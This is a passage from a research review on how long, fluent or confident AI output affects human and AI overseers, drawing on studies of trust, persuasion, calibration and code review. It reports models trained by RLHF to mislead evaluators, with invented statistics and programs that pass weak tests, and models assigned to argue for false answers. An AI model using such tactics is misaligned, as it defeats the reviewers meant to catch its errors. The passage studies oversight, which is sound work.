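| Chen and colleagues | Length limited to one sentence | Yes | No correct answer to reach | Higher ratings with more agents, but not significantly |
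| Riedl and colleagues | No | Yes | Changed attention, not shown to change decisions | 77% did not see it as part of the team or leading it |
| Johnson and colleagues | Varied with the layout | Steered some discussions | Rated influence similar in each layout | Not tested by a vote |

The best evidence on outcomes comes from *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that varied how much the AI knew. 81 teams had to choose the best of several options when the relevant facts were spread among the members. Teams with an AI that held all the facts decided more accurately than all-human teams. Teams whose AI held only some of the facts did no better than all-human teams, partly because they mistrusted it. The better-informed AI's influence was therefore at least partly earned. None of these experiments gave an AI a bad proposal and varied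 how much the AI said in its favour, which would be needed to show unearned influence.

Evidence about leadership is just as limited, because none of the studies repeated the vote that MacLaren and colleagues used. Calling an AI a teammate doesn't imply respect for its judgement. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of student teams, some students had a supportive agent and others had one focused on thinking through the task. Those with the supportive agent used more words for teammates and peers in their reflections, but rated it as less helpful.

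### Why an overseer is not a peer

Unlike a spoken meeting, a text chat lets everybody contribute at once. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, students with an AI teammate did send fewer messages than students in all-human teams (17 against 22), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

An overseer doesn't have to compete for a turn, but her reading time is limited. Suppose she has 15 minutes for each report and reads 240 words a minute. A 600-word report leaves her 12.5 minutes for checking, and a 2,400-word report leaves her 5. A longer report could therefore weaken her review even if it didn't raise the system's status.

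People may also discount what a group member says if they know it is an AI. Talking a lot can make a person look committed to the task, but in the survival exercise the agent's long messages helped students identify it, and they then gave it clerical work. Verbosity may therefore lower an AI's standing in a group even when it would help a person's.

This discount seems to weaken when AI members are in the majority, though Chen and colleagues studied only a small group. That could matter for an overseer who supervises several agents. Agents that run on the same model are likely to start from similar ideas, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent colleagues.

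The overseer's formal role is probably the most important difference. She can reject the output, and she has reason to be careful because she may have to answer for the result. A student in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) argued that an AI shouldn't count as a team member because it can't take responsibility for what it says. If overseers think the same way, they should give its judgements less weight than a colleague's.

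However, people who have the authority to reject or exclude an AI don't always use it. Pairs who had invited Lisa to the table could remove her with one click, but most kept her even when she visibly frustrated them. The students in the survival exercise were free to ignore the agent, but they still asked it which items mattered. An overseer might likewise ask a system to summarise its own work and point out anything that needs attention. She may then never look at the part that is wrong, even though she can still reject the work.

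## Whether long or confident answers deserve more trust

An overseer who asks a system what needs her attention isn't necessarily being careless, because the system may be the better judge. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, compares people with AI models on questions about real scenes. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, the figures were 85.6% and 71.3%. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, and people still beat all the base models on simulated scenes.)

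Suppose a question has two options, the reviewer and the system are as accurate as in that second comparison, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

$$\frac{0.856 \times 0.287}{0.856 \times 0.287 + 0.144 \times 0.713} \approx 0.71$$

A reviewer who always backed herself would lose about seven of every ten disagreements.

Detail can be evidence, too. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed models to argue for answers that were sometimes true and sometimes false. The odds that a model used mathematics were about 2.6 times as high when its answer was true. When its answer was false, it made false statements in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when its answer was true. A reader who can follow the reasoning therefore has something to check, which a bare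 verdict wouldn't give her. (A model that makes an honest mistake may argue differently from one under orders to mislead.)

The argument from accuracy supports trusting the system regardless of how long its answers are. Only the argument from detail supports trusting longer answers more, and how much more has to be measured.

### How much a clue should count

Bayes' rule gives the answer. The odds that an answer is right should be multiplied by how much more often right answers are long than wrong ones are:

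$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{long})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{long})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{long} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{long} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

In an invented example, a system is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. It writes at length in 55% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so right answers are 1.1 times as likely to be long. The odds that a long answer is right are therefore 4.4 to 1, or 81.5%. A reader who assumes right answers are twice as likely to be long would put the odds at 8 to 1, or 88.9%, which includes 7.4 percentage points of unearned confidence.

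The same overreaction has different effects at different levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy of the system | Justified confidence in a long answer | Reader's confidence | Unearned | Errors per 100 long answers | Errors she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 14.3 points | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| 80% | 81.5% | 88.9% | 7.4 points | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| 95% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 2.0 points | 4.6 | 2.6 |

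As systems improve, the unearned part of the reader's trust shrinks in percentage points, but she underestimates the number of remaining errors by a larger factor. At 50% accuracy there are 1.4 times as many errors as she expects, and at 95% there are 1.8 times as many. If she decides how much to check based on how many errors she expects, better systems don't solve the problem.

The rule applies to expressed confidence as well as length, and the ratio can fall below 1. If a system writes more when a question is hard, its long answers might be wrong more often than its short ones, and then a reader should trust a long answer less.

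### Length and accuracy in a radiology test

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, measured this relation directly. They gave 34 language models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, first with only the question and options, and then, in a second condition, with a report of relevant evidence as well. An automated pipeline compiled each report from a curated radiology source, and every model got the same report for a given question.

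Without the report, right answers had a median length of 280 tokens (pieces of words) and wrong ones 256. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random right answer is longer than a random wrong one, minus the chance that it is shorter. Delta was 0.04, so the right answer would be longer about 52% of the time. With the report, the medians were 660 tokens for right answers and 668 for wrong ones, and delta was −0.004.

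If the lengths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and "long" means above the midpoint between them, a delta of 0.04 gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.06. The models were right about 74% of the time without the report, so a long answer would have deserved about 75% confidence. Length deserved no weight when the models had the report.

The same data also give some support for trusting longer answers. The evidence report more than doubled the length of the answers, and average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. A reader who saw an equal mix of both kinds, and could tell them apart only by length, would be right to multiply her odds that an answer is correct by about 1.24 if it was the longer kind. But the improvement presumably came from the evidence, so telling a system to write more wouldn't produce it.

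This is good evidence that length is a poor guide, but it has some limits. The researchers pooled models whose accuracy without the report ranged from 37% to 88%, so the relation could be stronger within a single model. The questions were multiple-choice, with short, definite answers, and the relation could differ for a ten-page plan. The models date from early 2026 or before.

Agreement between models was a far better clue to correctness than length. Without the shared evidence report, the typical share of models behind the most popular answer was 88% when that answer was right and 56% when it was wrong (delta 0.82). An overseer with access to several different models would learn much more by comparing their answers than by looking at the length of one. Agreement can also mislead. With the report, agreement rose, but the most popular answer was wrong on 20 questions, up from 16 without it.

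### Stated confidence and accuracy

The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and models give a numerical confidence with each answer. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results that Scale AI published on 1 May 2026. Their calibration error compares the models' stated confidence with their accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
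|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |

Gemini would have had about the same error if it had claimed to be 97% sure of every answer. All these models are now out of date, and the benchmark's makers chose questions that earlier models had failed, so overconfidence in everyday use is probably smaller. Still, nobody should have taken these models' stated confidence at face value.

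Stated confidence can still be useful when calibration error is large, because calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model whose stated confidence is 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but a reader who learned the pattern could identify every wrong answer. The table doesn't show whether any of these models follow such a pattern.

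When a model is asked about a supplied document, the fact that it answers at all can be very strong evidence that the document contains the information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of documents that were identical except that one lacked the information the question asked for. The models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the information was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. They were therefore about 29 times as likely to answer when they had the information (0.992 / 0.034).

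But that test was deliberately easy. On the paper's composite score for epistemic honesty, the same models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, and differences in their ability to find an answer in a document couldn't explain the spread. How much weight a confident tone deserves depends heavily on which model produced it and whether the model was given the source. Trust developed while using one system could easily be misplaced in another.

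### What a high average leaves out

One could defend deference by arguing that these concerns don't matter when a system is right 97% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built by Google researchers, that helps to test this argument. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

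The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The gap was far larger for some weaker models. One solved nearly every family of questions at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

The best models could show this drop even if they are as accurate as the single-try score suggests, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time ($0.97^4 \approx 0.885$). The lower figure shows how quickly a small error rate adds up. If an agent carries out 20 steps at 97% each and a single mistake spoils the task, it finishes without an error only 54% of the time.

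The average also says nothing about where the errors are. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. An overseer who knew only the overall score would trust the system too much on pictures and perhaps too little on text. She couldn't rely on her own sense of difficulty either, because the researchers chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. (They also kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed in testing, so these error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general.)

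Rankings by average score can mislead in a similar way. In *SO-Arena* (2026), the two most reliable of 18 models ranked only eighth and sixth in performance. The paper's measure of reliability includes whether a model keeps its answer when the options are reordered.

When a system's answers are good on average, an overseer is justified in starting with a high level of trust, and she would reject a lot of good work if she ignored that average. But she can't tell from the average which answers to reject, and style can interfere with that part of her job.

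### Do people withdraw trust after errors?

Unearned authority wouldn't last long if overseers trusted a system less as they saw it fail. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people do this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct. Over the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

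Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the final question was one they felt unsure about. The table shows how often they adopted the adviser's answer.

| Adviser's record | Told the correct answers | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Participants also seemed to start with high trust and lose it only when they saw proof of mistakes. This resembles how people treated confident human advisers whose errors they couldn't see.

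Most participants followed the adviser again even with proof that it had made four mistakes in a row. This may be partly reasonable. Suppose a participant's earlier experience with similar advisers amounted to ten answers, eight of them right. Four errors would bring the record to 8 right out of 14, or 57%, which is still better than guessing. However, participants had rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them seem to have followed advice they said they wouldn't rely on.

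The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The adviser argued for the wrong answer to the final question, which was the one each student was most confidently right about. With feedback, students gave in 67% of the time to an adviser that had always been right and 21% of the time to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

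Some students in this experiment had no discussion and saw only a line naming one answer as correct. They accepted the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a discussion. This 25-point difference is large, and it is close to a direct measurement of $E_{\text{wrong}}$. It reflects more than style, because the discussions also added arguments and the model could respond to objections. But the arguments supported a false answer, so whatever persuaded the students had not made the answer more likely to be right.

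Discussion may help people as well. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last discussions from all four experiments, in which people couldn't tell from the model's record whether its current answer was right. Models persuaded people who disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Being convinced therefore has a likelihood ratio of 81/71, or about 1.14, as evidence that the model is right. A reader who starts out 50% sure that the model is right should be only 53% sure after being convinced.

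This advantage for the truth was larger among people who were more confident in their first answer. The researchers estimated it at about 1 percentage point for those who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert were not.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, and it was already ahead in the first discussion. Its messages were about four times as long, which could have made them more persuasive, but it also used far more mathematics, and the human advisers were other participants who often didn't know the answer. In all of these experiments, the models argued for assigned positions and nobody had a financial reason to be accurate. An overseer with her job at stake might be more careful,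 but she would often not get quick feedback.

### When the AI disagrees

Other research suggests that people are quick to dismiss an AI system that contradicts them. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments by one of the school's researchers and Silvia Dello Russo. People tended to dismiss contradictory suggestions from AI when events matched their expectations, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning, but when something unexpected happened, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own.

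A larger experiment points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings. On average, AI advice moved them away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and offered more considerations for their side than against it. Most of the experts surveyed had not predicted this shift. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect.

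People may even resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a human. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people don't bother to argue when they think the other side can't be persuaded, so they come up with fewer reasons for their own view. Telling them that the AI could change its mind made them argue more and reduced the AI's persuasive advantage.

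These findings are easier to reconcile if discounting depends on having a settled view to defend. Jones and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, found that people with firmer initial views were harder to sway.

But discounting an AI's answers isn't the same as judging them well. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An overseer who dismisses every contradiction will reject many of the corrections she most needs, and may still accept a fluent mistake that matches what she already thought.

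Whether people can reply also matters. In Tomaino's experiments, the AI lost its advantage over a human when people received a message they couldn't answer. A finished report is a message of this kind. By contrast, an overseer who discusses a plan with an agent could argue back, but may not think it worth the effort.

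## What happens to the quality of review

An overseer can find an AI system's answer too believable and still catch its mistake, perhaps because a test fails or her firm makes her open every cited case. Long, fluent text damages oversight only if she lets through errors that she would have caught in plainer text.

A reviewer could start approving more wrong outputs for two reasons. She might become more lenient, so that she needs more suspicion before she flags anything, or she might become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. She can correct leniency by being stricter, though she will then reject more good work. If she has become worse at telling them apart, she needs more time, better information or better tools.

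### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, long a standard tool in research on people who monitor machines, measures the two separately. It assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion, that wrong outputs arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags every output above some threshold. Let $H$ be the share of wrong outputs that she flags and $F$ the share of right outputs that she flags. Then

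$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong outputs arouse and the average that right ones do, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell them apart. The criterion, $c$, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive $c$ means that she leans towards accepting, and a negative one that she leans towards flagging.

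In the invented example of 100 answers, the reviewer accepted more wrong answers when the text was long and fluent. The same figures, turned into shares flagged, give:

| | Wrong answers flagged ($H$) | Right answers flagged ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Long and fluent | 40% | 3% | 1.63 | 1.07 |

She has become more lenient and less sensitive. If her sensitivity had stayed at 1.90 while she became lenient enough to flag only 3% of the right answers, she would still have flagged about 51% of the wrong ones. So leniency accounts for about 9 points of the 20-point fall, and lower sensitivity for the other 11.

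To tell whether people have lost the ability to spot errors or are accepting everything, researchers have to show them right outputs as well as wrong ones. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues used only wrong advice, so they can't distinguish the two. The longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested raised people's confidence but didn't improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who approves anything above a fixed level of confidence would therefore approve more wrong answers along with more right ones.

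### The time that reading takes

A longer report can also leave a reviewer less time to check its claims. Suppose she has ten minutes, reads 250 words a minute and needs a minute to check each claim. A 300-word report with ten claims takes 1.2 minutes to read, which leaves time to check eight of them. A 1,500-word report with the same ten claims takes 6 minutes, which leaves time to check four.

Suppose one claim in a report is wrong, she picks claims to check at random, and a check always exposes an error. She then catches the error 80% of the time with the short report and 40% with the long one. If she also flags 5% of sound reports by mistake, her $d'$ falls from 2.49 to 1.39, and her criterion $c$ rises from 0.40 to 0.95. Her criterion rises because she accepts whatever she had no time to check, although she trusts the system no more than before. A higher criterion in an experiment therefore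 doesn't necessarily mean more trust.

The extra words could be worth reading if they told her where to find the evidence for each claim. If this halved the time per check, she could make eight checks in the remaining four minutes. Padding has no such benefit, and if she skims it, she could miss the claims that most need checking.

Without a deadline, the reviewer has to decide for herself how long to check, and her decision depends on how often she thinks the system is wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. Let $\hat{q}$ be her estimate of the chance that a draft contains an error, $\kappa$ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, $R$ the minutes needed to repair it, and $L$ the minutes it will cost somebody later if it gets through. The chance of finding an error within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. To keep the total expected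 time as low as possible, she should check for

$$V^* = \kappa \,\ln\!\left(\frac{\hat{q}\,(L - R)}{\kappa}\right)$$

minutes, or not at all if this is negative.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. If 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer knows it, she checks for 12.3 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. If polished prose leads her to think the rate is only 5% when it is still 10%, she checks for 8.9 minutes, and 1.7% of drafts go out with an error, twice as many as before. Anyone timing her would think she had become more efficient.

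The model also implies that a well-informed reviewer misses errors in the same 0.85% of drafts whether the system errs in 10% of them or in 2%, because she checks less when the system is better. Greater accuracy makes the work faster, but it doesn't make the finished product more reliable until the system's error rate falls below 0.85%. The model is deliberately simple and assumes at most one important error per draft and no false alarms. It shows how too much confidence in the system could lead reviewers to miss errors, but not how much fluent text lowers their estimate of the risk.

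### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

The strongest human evidence that a change in AI output can lead reviewers to pass more mistakes comes from an experiment with small models that are now long outdated. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's outputs from before and after a round of training that rewarded approval. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.)

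Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions about long passages. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

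The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on people's evaluations of arguments on the same kind of task and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, a check similar to the students' own.

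| | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | All judgements mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

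Leniency can't explain that result. A more lenient evaluator approves more right answers as well as more wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points but approvals overall rose by only 6. If about half of the answers were wrong, those extra mistakes alone would have raised overall approval by 12 points, so the evaluators must have approved fewer of the right answers. They had become worse at telling right from wrong. (This arithmetic is rough, because the researchers counted accepted errors only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.)

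The evaluators also made an effort. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

It is harder to say how much of this came from style. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and kept its argument consistent. The earlier version sometimes defended one option and ended up supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. A consistent argument is easier to follow, but an evaluator who believes an invented statistic is responding to content, not style. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make errors harder to catch, but they did not show that length or smooth prose was the cause.

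Fluency played little part in the programming results. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and less modular, so the students stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. Text that is hard to read can also weaken review if it leads reviewers to rely on a check that wrong output can pass.

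Difficult material may also push reviewers towards judging by appearance. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people rate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed mistakes as credible. They also often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. An evaluator who confuses relevance with correctness may rate a tidy, on-topic answer as correct. However, the researchers changed the rating forms as well as the tasks between rounds, so the new forms could have caused the shift, as could fatigue.

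### How people check during ordinary use

People who miss a chatbot's errors seem to work differently from people who catch them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* describes an experiment in which 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted falsehoods. The researchers logged their clicks, scrolling and typing. Participants who let more falsehoods into their final work tended to skip the task instructions, keep going back to the chatbot's answer and paste in whole sections. Participants who let in fewer falsehoods read the instructions carefully first and edited what they had pasted.

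Some participants hesitated over a false claim, asked the chatbot that had made the claim about it, and then accepted it anyway. The study found only correlations and did not vary the style of the answers. Less interested participants may have both pasted more and cared less about mistakes. The time limits also made it hard to finish without the chatbot.

People often don't question a chatbot's claims. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of these, the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

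Users may have checked some of the seven in ten answers for which the transcripts show no check, since they can look something up elsewhere without mentioning it. The transcripts also don't show whether the answers were right. An AI classifier sorted the replies, and the researchers didn't measure how many checks it missed. They adjusted for answer length but didn't examine its effect, so the study doesn't show whether people question long answers less.

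The conversations do show that answers rarely made checking easy. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address, though some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. A phrase like "according to the official guidance" gives the reader a reason to believe a claim without a way to check it. This is a problem for a reviewer short of time, who has to find the guidance herself.

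### Reviewing AI-written code

Code review is a useful test because errors in code are fairly clearly defined and the reviewers have relevant training. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks something that must be true of a program's result, such as that a list is sorted. A wrong assertion can reject good programs or let bad ones through.

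The programmers correctly flagged 49.0% of the wrong assertions and mistakenly flagged 26.1% of the right ones. This gives a $d'$ of about 0.62 and a $c$ of about 0.33, so they had little ability to tell right assertions from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting them. If 80 of 100 assertions were right, reviewers like these would accept about 69, of which 10 would be wrong. They would reduce the error rate among accepted assertions only from 20% to 15%, and would reject 21 right assertions in the process.

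The programmers were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong (roughly 4 out of 5). Those who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. The most deceptive item concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed when an element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% accepted the right one.

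Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgements, though the researchers had expected them to. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than those who read exact comments, and more confident than those who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). An incomplete explanation may be persuasive because it is simpler than the code it describes.

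This is close to the feared effect of AI prose on reviewers, but it isn't quite a style effect, because the incomplete comments differed from the exact ones in content. The researchers also found no sign that comments in general made programmers more likely to accept wrong assertions in particular, which is modest evidence against the idea that any fluent explanation makes reviewers less careful. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would make fewer errors, but those errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

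Reviewers' understanding may suffer even when the AI gives no explanation that could mislead them. In the experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers generally understood generated code less well than code they had written themselves, and they knew it. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, one of them because the tests had passed. Seven had started asking for less code at a time, which suggests that some developers see the amount of code as part of the problem.

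Believing that code came from an AI system seems to make reviewers look at it for longer. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and swapped the labels between participants. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it had the label. The label did not change how their eyes moved across the code, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness.

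Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so more looking might improve detection. Their own files contained planted faults, but they did not count how many the participants found. The participants also knew that their eyes were being tracked, and a tired reviewer on her twentieth change of the day may not give the label as much attention.

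#### Pull requests and their descriptions

Records of real software projects cover far more reviews, but they don't show what reviewers missed. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents. Only OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists in its descriptions. Projects merged 82.6% of its pull requests, the highest share of the five. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot wrote the most text, and projects merged 59.0% of Claude Code's pull requests and 43.0% of Copilot's.

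Long descriptions did not clearly make approval more likely. Tidy ones may have, but Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to review and less likely to go wrong. Watanabe and colleagues warn that simpler changes or better code may explain the differences in approval.

Many of these decisions seem to have involved little visible review. Half of the completed Codex pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute of opening, and only 22% of all the agents' pull requests received a reviewer's comment. A minute is too short to read much of a description, let alone the code. The developer who requested the change may have already read it inside Codex. If not, the wording of the description can hardly have influenced the decision.

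Reviewers don't seem to routinely approve agents' work without checking it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, but the difference was small and statistically significant for only two of the five agents. Reviewers left more comments on the work of four of the five agents than on comparable human work. The extra comments could reflect careful scrutiny or just more problems in the code.

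Research on pull request descriptions that people wrote before AI agents existed is consistent with the idea that longer descriptions slow review more than they improve the chance of approval. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a longer description had no significant link with the decision to merge but was the strongest predictor of how long the pull request stayed open. Complicated changes need both more explanation and more review, so the length may not have caused the delay. In the paper's own analysis of 80,000 pull requests, saying what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of both acceptance and reviewer engagement, so this request may matter more than the description's length.

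### When AI systems do the reviewing

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another's work. Experiments on AI reviewers can test many more conditions than experiments on people, but an AI reviewer doesn't get tired or read at 250 words a minute, and it may react to text quite differently. The results are mainly useful for suggesting what to look for in people.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separated sensitivity from criterion directly. Five models reviewed recommendations for restaurants that had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Some recommendations violated one requirement, and the reviewers were always shown a customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same but varied the trace, an account of the steps the recommending system claimed to have taken. In the most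 elaborate version, the system claimed to have double-checked the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated.

The results are the reverse of what a worry about gullibility would predict:

| Trace | Wrong work rejected | Right work rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
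| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The reviewers' ability to tell good work from bad stayed roughly level, but they became more inclined to reject, apparently because more claimed steps gave them more to doubt. Some of the mistaken rejections arose because the customer reviews in these trials didn't say which restaurant they described. Adding that label reduced mistaken rejections a lot, but in three of the models they still rose with the detail of the trace. The other two, both versions of Claude Opus, barely reacted to the detail. The researchers attribute the effect more to the trace's claims of checking than to its length, partly because the longest trace caused no more rejections than the one before it.

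The experiment can't show whether an elaborate trace would hide an error that is hard to see, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was in plain view. But it does give a reason not to assume that more text always makes reviewers more lenient. Reviewers who find a long justification suspicious might behave the same way.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer's belief about reliability affects its checking. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up lines of the companies' accounts one at a time. One figure was wrong in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer knew this rate, it made lookups for every brief, and no errors got through in 40 reviews. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs.

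Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. It missed the other errors because it never looked up the lines that would have exposed them. Its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, and under those penalties a full check wasn't worthwhile below an error rate of 4.5%. Skipping the full check was sensible given the error rate it was told, but that rate was false. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

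Confident prose might give a human overseer the same false impression without stating a number. If so, testing how well she evaluates the claims she checks would miss the problem, because the harm occurs when she decides which claims to check. But an explicit error rate is a much stronger signal than a confident tone, and Lijo didn't vary tone.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, also used AI judges, as stand-ins for non-expert readers. They had language models explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then had models judge the forecasts with and without the explanations. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but the researchers report that the explanations raised the judges' confidence. A control condition suggested that the increase came from the presence of text rather than its content. When the inputs were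 unlike the data the forecasting system had learned from, explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

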